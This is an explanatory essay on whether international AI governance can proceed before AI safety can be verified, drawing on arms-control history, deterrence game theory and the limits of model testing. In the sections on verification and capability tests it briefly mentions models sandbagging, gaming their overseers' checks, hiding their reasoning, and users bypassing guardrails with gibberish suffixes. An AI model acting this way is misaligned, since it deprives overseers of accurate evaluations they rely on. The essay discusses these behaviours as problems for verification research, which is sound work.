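# Can AI governance proceed before AI safety can be verified? Regulation, verification and the stability of deterrence

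## What does it mean to verify an AI system, and why might that have to come first?

AI governance covers the laws, treaties, standards and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of the binding rules so far are domestic or regional, but some of the dangers cross borders. A model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, or one that its own developers can't control, is a problem for every country, wherever it was trained. Governments and researchers have therefore started to ask what limits states might accept together. This soon raises a practical difficulty, because a state that accepts a limit wants to know whether its rivals are keeping it too.

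Verification is a term from arms control. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) uses a definition from United Nations disarmament researchers, in which one party gathers and analyses information to judge whether another is meeting its obligations. Gathering the information is called monitoring, while verification is the judgement itself, which has to satisfy someone other than the party under scrutiny. Researchers often call the party that must show its compliance the Prover, and the party that checks the Verifier. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a verification system serves to detect cheating, to deter it by making detection likely, and to let honest parties show that they are honest.

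Mittelsteadt warns that computer scientists also use "verification" to mean something else, which is checking whether software behaves as it should. Suppose a treaty forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, the standard count of the arithmetic that goes into a model). An inspector could establish that a country had complied and still not know whether its models were safe. A country could also break the rule with a harmless model. The rule limits computing power as a measurable proxy for danger. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their own proposals could show that a model stayed below X operations, or scored below Y on a risk test, but not whether X and Y were the right limits.

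Verification is harder when less of the activity can be observed. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) compares checking that a child has brushed their teeth with checking that a nuclear-armed rival is keeping a treaty. Parents need no special tools because the answer is usually obvious, while the rival state hides much of what it does and may be trying to mislead inspectors. Harack places AI near the nuclear end of that range. *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) notes in passing that even a person standing next to a computer learns almost nothing about what it is computing without special tools. Some people in the industry want governments to start preparing now. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in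 case one becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

### Four kinds of claim

An AI treaty could require a Verifier to confirm very different kinds of claims. Roughly from easiest to hardest, these are claims about hardware, which model is running, what that model can do, and how it will behave.

A hardware rule might require each party to declare every site with more than 5,000 advanced AI chips, and to notify the others before using them for a training run above an agreed size. Such rules apply to large physical objects. Baker and colleagues estimate that near-frontier development takes thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a similar reason for starting with hardware, which is that developers of leading models can't do without computing power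 and are set to rely on it even more. The *Summary* (2026) of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, separates tracking where the chips are from confirming that they aren't doing large-scale training. A party could cheat by hiding a data centre, or by declaring it and lying about the work it does. Baker and colleagues stress that finding a building falls far short of knowing what the machines inside are computing.

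Then there is the question of which model is running. An example rule: a company must serve the public the same model that it handed to the testers, rather than testing a tame one and selling another. One tool for this is the cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Mittelsteadt's illustration is the Book of Genesis. Its 39,808 words go in and a string of 64 characters comes out. Change a letter of the text and the string changes drastically, yet nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text. Mittelsteadt had the code of weapons systems in mind, but the trick works on any file, including a model. An inspector can keep the hash without ever holding the model, and compare it later with a fresh one. (A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed. Showing that the chips are really running that file takes more.)

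A claim about capability is about what the model can do if someone asks it to. A rule might forbid the wide release of any model that gives a novice substantial help towards a weapon of mass destruction, as measured by an agreed test. A working recipe proves that the model has the capability, but if the model doesn't produce one, it may be unable to, the tester may have asked badly, or the model may have been sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. The Verifier also has reasons to keep the questions secret. A Prover who has seen them can "teach to the test", as Harack puts it, and questions about biological weapons may themselves contain dangerous knowledge.

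Claims about how a model will behave are harder still to verify, because they cover situations that nobody has tried. A rule based on such a claim, called a safety property, might ban deploying any model that would act against its operators. Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, describe two obstacles. First, engineers can plan tests of ordinary software around a mental picture of how it works, but AI systems behave oddly in unfamiliar situations. For example, users have bypassed language models' guardrails by adding apparent gibberish to a request. Second, testers need a specification of what the system must do, and "fairness" and compliance with international law have no agreed mathematical definition to test against. Wallin and Reddie call this the specification problem. A capable model may also understand how its overseers check it and game the check, which Dafoe (2018), in *AI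 Governance*, counts among the reasons why empirical safety tests may not be enough.

The ordering isn't strict, since a small hidden cluster of chips may be harder to find than a standard capability test is to run. But the list does divide in the middle, because a verifier can in principle settle questions about chips and a model's identity without understanding the model, whereas questions about its capability and behaviour require some understanding of it.

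### Deterrence and equilibrium

Finding violations doesn't prevent them. Deterrence aims to prevent them by making would-be violators expect to lose more than they gain. It can work by punishment, which imposes a penalty afterwards, or by denial, which makes a violation likely to fail and so leaves little to gain from trying.

A tram company can deter fare dodging by punishment, fining people who board without tickets, or by denial, installing gates that won't open without one. If a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and inspectors check one trip in ten, a passenger who never pays expects to lose €6 a trip in fines. That is twice the fare, so buying a ticket is cheaper. If every passenger reasons this way, and the company has its own reasons to keep checking, the result is an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its strategy alone. The company needs those reasons because once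 everybody pays, the inspectors' wages start to seem wasted, and if it stops checking, passengers will start dodging fares again.

Now suppose the ticket reader breaks and flags half of the passengers it checks at random, whether or not they have a ticket. A fare dodger expects to lose €3 a trip in fines, while an honest passenger expects to lose €6, the €3 fare plus the same €3 in undeserved fines. The fine is as large as before, but it no longer deters anyone, because paying the fare doesn't make a passenger less likely to be fined.

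States face a harder version of this. Deterrence between them is stable only if the equilibrium survives false alarms (signals of a violation when there was none), political crises and changes in the technology. Harack and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperation can hold if each can tell when the other has cheated and enough rounds lie ahead for punishment to hurt. They contrast wars between states, which are rare, with cyber attacks, which are common. An invaded state knows who attacked it and can hit back, whereas a hacked state often can't tell who did it.

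### The argument in five steps

The case for putting verification first goes like this:

1. States accept limits on AI only if they can see that their rivals are keeping them.
2. The limits that matter concern properties of AI systems, meaning what the systems can do and how they will behave.
3. Nobody can yet check those properties well enough to satisfy a rival.
4. So effective international regulation must wait until verification catches up.
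5. In the meantime states can't tie threats reliably to violations, so deterrence of dangerous AI use may have no stable equilibrium.

Step 4 depends on all of the first three. Step 2 is easy to overlook, but it is the only link between step 1, which is about whether a party has kept a rule, and step 3, which is mostly about whether a model is safe. Someone who thinks that a cap on computing power would remove much of the danger can accept all of step 3 and still reject the conclusion.

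The wording of step 4 is ambiguous too. "Wait" could mean that states should not bother negotiating until the tools exist, or only that a treaty shouldn't take effect before they do. "Effective" could mean that a rule changes what developers do or that it makes a catastrophe less likely, and a rule might well do one without the other. The step is also about international regulation. A government can order its own companies to allow inspections, but it can't order a rival state to do so. Domestic and international regulation do affect each other, though. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that lawmakers in both the United States and China seemed to be backing off from stricter rules at home for fear of falling behind the other country.

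Different evidence bears on each step. Step 1 is a historical generalisation, so it can be tested against the record of arms control, especially any treaties that states signed without a good way to check compliance. Step 2 depends on how closely chips and computing power track the danger, and how much a monitor can learn from them. Step 3 depends on the current state of model testing. Existing AI laws and international commitments bear on step 4, since regulators wrote them before anyone could verify safety. The evidence on step 5 is partly mathematical, and concerns how likely detection has to be and how many false alarms there can be before a threat stops working. It also includes the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

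### Where the argument comes from

Much of this was already being discussed by 2018. In a research agenda published that year, Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether competitors would be able to agree on a common safety policy and whether anyone could verify compliance with it. Dafoe suggested one technical possibility, which was to keep a machine's objectives separate from its capabilities so that inspectors could examine the objectives without seeing most of the valuable secrets. Dafoe also guessed at the conditions under which states would cooperate on powerful AI. These included easy, public and fast verification of compliance, and little risk from being cheated, for example because of a long breakout time (the interval between a party's first move to cheat and the point when it reaches a decisive capability). AI looked worse than other fields on both counts,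 though Dafoe thought that technical inventions might help.

That is close to steps 1 and 3, but Dafoe didn't go on to step 4. In the agenda, he calls for immediate work on possible agreements and describes an international agency to set safety standards as "almost certainly worth pursuing".

Mittelsteadt put the idea bluntly in a 2021 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University: "Without verification, international AI arms control lacks teeth." However, the report is about checking whether military machines such as drones contain AI and what that AI could control, not whether the AI is safe. Mittelsteadt's main proposal would let inspectors check a drone without understanding its AI or judging its safety. They would divide the drone into subsystems, open only the ones that matter, such as the part that releases weapons, and assume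 that every closed part contains AI. If an order to fire could come from a closed part, the drone would fail the inspection. If it could only come from an open part, inspectors could trace it back to a human being.

Mittelsteadt did not ask for perfect detection either. The report borrows its standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who wanted to catch any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Tools that fall short of this standard can still discourage cheating by a state that isn't sure it would get away with it. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) similarly thought that a total ban on military AI was unworkable, but that bans on some uses were possible if states were clear about what the ban covered and could verify one another's compliance.

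Wallin and Reddie come closest to connecting the political and technical halves of the argument. They observe that states rarely limit their own capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same, and that AI systems are unusually hard to specify and test. They then argue in the opposite direction from step 4. Methods for testing a system are largely separable from the methods that make it powerful, so rivals can share the testing methods without giving away their advantage. AI companies already do this, publishing safety research while guarding their training data and model designs. Wallin and Reddie wanted governments to begin at once, through existing bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and systems for reporting incidents.

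So the people who supplied the premises mostly didn't conclude that governance has to wait. More recent writing has sharpened the premises. Harack lists both deterrence and arms control among the things that depend on credible information, which is the idea behind step 5. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) raises a difficulty with the word "until" in step 4. Engineers can measure how often an instrument misses a violation or raises a false alarm, but how much remaining doubt a government should accept is a political decision, and opponents of a treaty can treat each imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify it.

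## Why do states reject arms limits they cannot check, and when have they accepted them?

Two rivals could both gain from a deal and still fail to make one, because neither knows whether the other will keep its word. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) illustrates this assurance dilemma with an interview in which JD Vance, the US vice president, was asked whether the country would pause its most advanced AI work if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well.

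Vance's answer fits step 1 of the argument, that states accept limits on AI only if they can see their rivals complying. But how much they need to see depends on the possible gain from cheating.

### The trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers two states that could each try to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. It adopts two assumptions from people who want the United States to race for it: whoever builds it first gains a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and put their own survival first. The paper argues that these assumptions weigh strongly against racing, because a state should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence to building it alone. A nuclear-armed rival that saw such an advantage coming would have reason to attack the project before it finished.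 Losing control of a system that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would be catastrophic. Even if its builders kept control, those few people would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Some made-up payoffs for one of the two states show how it works:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
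| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as racing if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, which requires *p* to be at least two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 70% should therefore hold back, while one that puts it at 60% should race, even though it would much prefer that neither country raced.

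Verification can help here just by raising *p*. It doesn't have to change the payoffs, and it doesn't have to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman add that the required level of trust falls as mutual restraint becomes more attractive. Their own illustration uses payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0 in place of 4, 3, 2 and 0, and with those numbers a one-in-nine chance that the rival will hold back is enough. (Their table prints the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, but the text makes the intended order clear.)

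They also give an example in which a rational government races. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. By the same reasoning, it would stop if inspections or intelligence reports convinced it that the chance of China building one was below 10%.

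If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any *p*. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust cannot solve it, because even a government certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back.

Detection can make restraint worthwhile again, provided that a penalty follows. Suppose each state has an even chance of catching the other in time to join the race, in which case both end up with 2. Racing against a restrained rival now yields 5 half the time and 2 half the time, an average of 3.5, so holding back is better again. A state that holds back while its rival races now gets 1 on average instead of 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same, as in the original game. But this works only if the victim finds out early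 enough to catch up.

*The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treats the race between the United States and China for artificial general intelligence as winner-takes-all. Everyone faces the danger of extinction but only the winner gains supremacy, so each government's rational move is to ignore the danger. The article calls this situation the "suicide region". Both governments understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

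That account conflates two motives that call for different remedies. In a trust dilemma, states race because they fear a rival will get there first, and good evidence that the rival is holding back would relieve that fear. A state that wants supremacy would still have reason to race despite such evidence. The Lowy Institute article concludes that the players must restructure the game rather than rely on trust, which is right if they want supremacy. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty might need hardly any enforcement, but that holds only if states gain less from racing alone than from mutual restraint.

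Nobody has measured these payoffs, and the two governments may see them differently. Daley points out that a country expecting to win a lasting lead has little reason to join a monitoring scheme that would warn its rivals, even if the country in second place would like one.

### The price of letting inspectors in

The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals could save some of that money by agreeing to smaller forces that preserved their relative strength, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why. The usual explanation is that rivals fear secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could dispel this fear by giving inspectors enough access.

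The trouble is that inspectors see other things too. Someone who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off, and they build a model of it in which state B might arm in secret while state A tries to find out. In slightly simplified notation, B keeps to a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

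The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. A secret programme costs *k* and has a chance λ of succeeding in any one period, and success gains B *G* compared with facing A's punishment. The left-hand side is what B risks by trying. *S* is the value the deal creates by sparing both states an arms race or a war, and is the most A can offer B for complying. B loses this reward if the programme succeeds, since the new weapons then become obvious, or if A detects the programme first, which happens with probability τ. The discount factor δ weights future gains slightly less than present ones.

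Suppose a programme has a one-in-ten chance of success per period, a cost of 1 and a gain of 50, and the deal creates a value of 10. Ignoring the discount, B's temptation is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4, and its expected loss is 1 + 9τ, where τ is A's chance of noticing. So A needs at least a one-in-three chance of noticing. If the gain rises to 100, the temptation rises to 9 and A needs at least an eight-in-nine chance.

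This makes it harder to agree on limits for any AI that would be decisive and quick to build. It also explains why a partial limit can be easier to police than a ban. Coe and Vaynman observe that a rule allowing a country a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowing none, because a few hidden bombs matter far less when the country is already allowed a hundred.

So B's temptation sets a minimum level of monitoring. B's secrets set a maximum, the point beyond which A would learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to honour the deal. If the maximum is above the minimum, the two states can agree on something in between. Otherwise no deal is possible, even though both would benefit from one. If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the model implies that the states could always reach a deal, however great the temptation, and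 would never need perfect monitoring. (The model leaves out false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman note would make a deal harder to sustain.)

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Inspections could have exposed Saddam Hussein's security arrangements, because the office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded him, and he lived in presidential palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. He had good reason to worry, since the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow the regime and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. US officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman think that full inspections would have averted the 2003 war,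 but that Iraq couldn't safely accept them.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships under treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. Neither treaty provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear about any new one. Spies couldn't detect small excesses in tonnage, but nobody thought these mattered much. But a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers, so checking limits on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain didn't want any, partly because its own stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If France saw the shortages, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The powers never agreed on limits for air or land forces, and the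 naval treaties broke down in the mid-1930s, when Germany and Japan abandoned them.

The trade-off can become more or less severe, as it did during the talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Mobile launchers can hide from satellites, so the United States at first demanded inspections anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories, and decided they couldn't accept their own proposal. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections, with a sensor to pick out the forbidden missiles at one plant. American officials knew this would leave room for some cheating. In Moscow, the leadership had decided that its generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*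 (2026), Vaynman's book finds that political upheaval of this general kind can open the way to arms control between enemies, because changes of leader or social unrest create uncertainty.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, so we can't tell from them how often the trade-off prevents arms limits. But the theory does explain why the same governments limited battleships and failed to limit bombers in the same years.

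### Why the technology matters

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the trade-off severe, and look at two features. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Monitors have to look closely when military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and if the technology is also highly integrated, a close look exposes many unrelated secrets.

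| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of checking | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology after 1970: no new agreements |

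Nuclear power and nuclear weapons need much of the same equipment, for instance, so inspectors have to go inside the plants. States accept this because a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. They sorted 24 technologies into 29 historical episodes and judged that 23 of these strongly supported their theory and none contradicted it. Because they did both the sorting and the judging, the result is weaker evidence than it sounds.

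The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) show how a technology can move from one category to another. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and asked to inspect both missile bases and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch facilities for both. The Soviet Union refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from a few well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT I agreement of 1972 relied on "national technical means" of verification, in practice mostly satellites. Coe and Vaynman credit the success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American satellites had already identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, and credit the changes in the rockets instead. Either way, each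 country could now count the other's silos by satellite, without sending inspectors.

Space weapons, by contrast, became harder to identify. In the 1960s, American analysts could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or wreck it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. During the first round, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it.

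Vaynman and Volpe put military AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to limit it to fail. They suggest regulating what states do with the technology instead of what they possess. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which is hard to hide. But with this approach, other states learn of a violation only after the damage has happened.

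Katzke and Futerman accept this pessimism about AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence. They argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which outsiders could distinguish from ordinary AI work, and that superintelligence would not yet be part of the economy. A state could also reduce the risk to its secrets by keeping the training sites away from its military computers. They concede that the exception weakens if developers can spread training over many sites or use much less computing power. Daley is less hopeful even about large data centres, because a single cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley's view seems more realistic as long as the companies that build the most advanced models also sell them widely.

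### How much checking is enough?

The history of nuclear test bans suggests that secrets are only part of the difficulty. Total certainty about compliance is unobtainable, as Krass (1985) observed in a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, and the two superpowers approached the question of how much was enough from opposite ends. Americans considered a promise to disarm empty without controls, as Krass's SIPRI study puts it, while to the Soviet government, inspection without disarmament was little better than spying. The Soviet Union therefore wanted a commitment first and a discussion of methods later. (The argument over whether rules or verification should come first is thus about seventy years old.)

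By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had moved closer to agreeing on a complete nuclear test ban. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban would need some visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley stresses that neither figure was based on seismology. Other disagreements also remained. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two powers signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

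This is good evidence for step 1, because the superpowers dropped the part of the ban that they couldn't agree how to check. But it is poor evidence for step 4, the claim that effective regulation must wait for verification, because they banned the other tests straight away.

In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher follows the test-ban debate from the Eisenhower administration to Clinton's and finds that the usual American assumptions about verification got in the way of stable agreement. Daley retells one long-running dispute, about whether a country could hide a nuclear test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity to muffle the explosion. The physics was sound, but a cheat would also have needed suitable rock, a way to dig the cavity unnoticed, and luck in containing the radioactive debris. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, and supporters assumed it would be hard.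 A 1993 article with nearly the same title as Gallagher's book, *The politics of verification*, goes further. It accuses opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainties of seismic monitoring as a fatal flaw, and it blames successive US administrations that didn't want to stop testing for the lack of additional limits.

Coe and Vaynman, however, think that domestic hawks can block treaties only because the trade-off rules out monitoring strict enough to satisfy them. That may be true of hawks who worry about cheating, but those who simply want to keep testing would object to a test ban however good the monitoring was.

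Daley combines the two explanations in a feedback loop. His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size. The loop goes like this:

1. Each government worries about what its compliance records will give away. Records of chip use might expose the pace of a laboratory's experiments or the weak points in the country's computing supply. A rival could also store them and learn more from them later, with better AI.
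2. Each government therefore restricts what it hands over.
3. With less information, neither can be confident that the other is complying.
4. Opponents of the agreement point to this doubt and demand a stricter standard of proof.
5. A stricter standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the worry in step 1 worse.

Daley concludes that improving an AI monitor can leave less room for agreement. A system that is good at spotting a forbidden training run will also be good at extracting secrets from harmless-looking data, so a government may share less data with a more capable monitor.

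The loop is a theoretical argument, though parts of the historical record fit it. Each time Iraq refused access, the United States grew more suspicious and demanded more, and Iraq became more afraid of what inspectors would see. The INF talks are a counterexample, because the United States lowered its demands after considering the prospect of Soviet inspectors in its own factories, and a narrower form of inspection satisfied both sides. Reciprocity helped because each government had to accept the same access it demanded of the other, whereas Iraq had no such leverage over the United States.

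Daley has two proposals for slowing the loop. The first, "filterability", is to design monitoring channels that separate information about compliance from all other information and let the inspected country check what they have revealed. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. The second is to agree on plausible methods of cheating in advance and have a jointly trusted panel test them, so that opponents can't raise a new hypothetical loophole each time a deal is close.

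### Treaties with and without verification

The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and trying out ways to detect nuclear tests. Negotiators later built its ideas into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which covers underground explosions. Daley takes this as evidence that rivals can work on verification together before they agree on a rule. He also calls it an imperfect model, because the group worked within an established arms control system and there won't be twenty years to do the same for AI. Even with this technical work done, the US Senate voted against ratifying the treaty in 1999.

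The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the clearest exception to step 1. Governments signed a ban on a whole class of weapons with no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly ran a weapons programme. An anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk raised suspicion abroad, but outsiders couldn't establish the cause until relations improved. Later negotiations over a verification protocol failed, partly because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley also mentions disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

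States don't always insist on verification before they sign. But the convention didn't restrain one of its most powerful members, and the other members couldn't prove the violation while it was happening. The convention may have restrained other countries, but that is also hard to know without verification. Anyone who cites it as a model for AI has to explain why a superpower would take an unverified AI limit more seriously.

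The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, also has no verification provisions, but American officials believed they could check it themselves. According to Vaynman and Volpe, a 1966 US report concluded that bombs in orbit would be extremely hard to conceal. The naval treaties and SALT I worked in much the same way. Most of these cases are therefore consistent with step 1 if "check" includes satellites and spies. Step 1 is then less demanding than it first appears, because it requires only that rivals can observe what is limited well enough to respond in time, without inspectors or certainty.

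Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for verification, on criteria such as how deep inspectors could go and whether inspections happened automatically. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored only about 14 points higher on average than the rest, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The highest scores, all between 48 and 59, went to three treaties between Washington and Moscow and to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Wan and colleagues attribute this to politics more than danger. The superpowers were roughly equal, and each had the motive and the means to demand rigorous checks, whereas agreements among many countries tend to have weaker ones. They expect AI agreements to rely on reporting requirements rather than deep access to models. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure what a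 treaty provides for, not how much cheating it would catch.

New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, illustrates that last problem. It scored 57, just under the 59 of its predecessor, START I. Yet *Verification After the New START Treaty* (Smith, 2020) called its verification far less effective than START I's and argued that it allowed rapid breakout from its limits.

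New START failed because of political hostility, not breakout. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts that Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year later. Russia and the United States then failed to renew the treaty. The Iran deal, which scored 49, broke down after the United States withdrew. More inspectors wouldn't have saved either agreement, because in each case a government no longer wanted to take part. But hostility doesn't always prevent agreement. Egel and Vaynman, writing in War on the Rocks in 2021, found that rivals had agreed on arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones.

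## Can anyone verify today that an AI system is safe?

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no measurement comparable to those used in nuclear arms control can show that an AI model will cause harm before it does so. Their example is the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet Union's SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart with a neutron detector, because nuclear warheads give off neutrons and each missile carried a different arrangement of warheads. Trained experts can check a neutron reading against an objective standard.

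This supports step 3 of the argument, that nobody can yet check AI systems' capabilities and future behavior well enough to satisfy a rival. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, though, because the detector never established that a missile was safe. The reading showed only whether the treaty permitted the missile, and a permitted SS-25 could still destroy a city. Nuclear measurement also has gaps. Under New START, inspectors used neutron counts mainly to confirm that certain objects contained no nuclear material, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), and nobody has fully solved the problem of proving that a detector hasn't been tampered with.

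People want to know much more about an AI model than which of two types it belongs to.

### Capability tests and red-teaming

A capability test gives a model tasks and scores the results. Since a model can fail because the questions are bad or because it is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging), testers may also give it better tools, more attempts or extra training on the task. But they can't be sure that a determined criminal or a foreign government won't find a capability they missed.

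METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through sabotage. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR objected that the main evidence for a limit on what the model could do by itself was a small survey of Anthropic's employees. It wanted more falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. It also noted that nobody had used extra training to test how well the model could hide its reasoning.

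The tests also go out of date. MIRI judged in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Even people who see the same evidence can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and much other confidential data. If a treaty set its limit at a similar threshold, its members could end up in a dispute over a model they had all examined.

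In red-teaming, testers act as attackers or difficult users and try to provoke bad behaviour. The method is good at finding problems. In 2025 an automated red-teaming agent found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. With a real model, however, nobody knows how many bad behaviours there are to find.

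A model can also pass a safety test for the wrong reason. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) imagine a regulator testing whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests from children. If all the dangerous requests in the test happen to contain the word "help" and the safe ones don't, the toy could get full marks by refusing any request containing that word. It could then comply with "provide instructions for building a bomb", which doesn't contain it. Developers make this more likely if they keep adjusting a model until it passes, because they may be fitting it to quirks of the test.

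### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction *p* of the requests it gets in real use. Testers pick *n* of those requests at random, independently of one another, and see no failures. The chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So at 95% confidence, the failure rate after 10,000 clean tests could still be as high as about 0.03%. If people use the model a million times a day, that could mean anywhere from zero to 300 failures a day. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the testers would need about three million clean tests.

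Whether 300 failures a day matter depends on what they are. A company can tolerate 300 rude replies, but not 300 usable plans for a biological weapon. If the true failure rate is 0.03%, an attacker who makes 10,000 random attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers don't choose their attempts at random, so their chance could be higher.

The calculation also assumes the tests are independent. Suppose the 10,000 tests are 100 scenarios, each reworded 100 times. If the versions of a scenario tend to pass or fail together, the testers learn little more than they would from 100 tests, and the limit rises from 0.03% to about 3%.

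A more basic problem is that testers can't sample the requests a model will get after release. People put the model to uses the testers never thought of and connect it to tools that didn't exist during testing. Some look for its weak points. The 0.03% limit applies only to requests like those in the test, and it doesn't measure how often the model will get other kinds.

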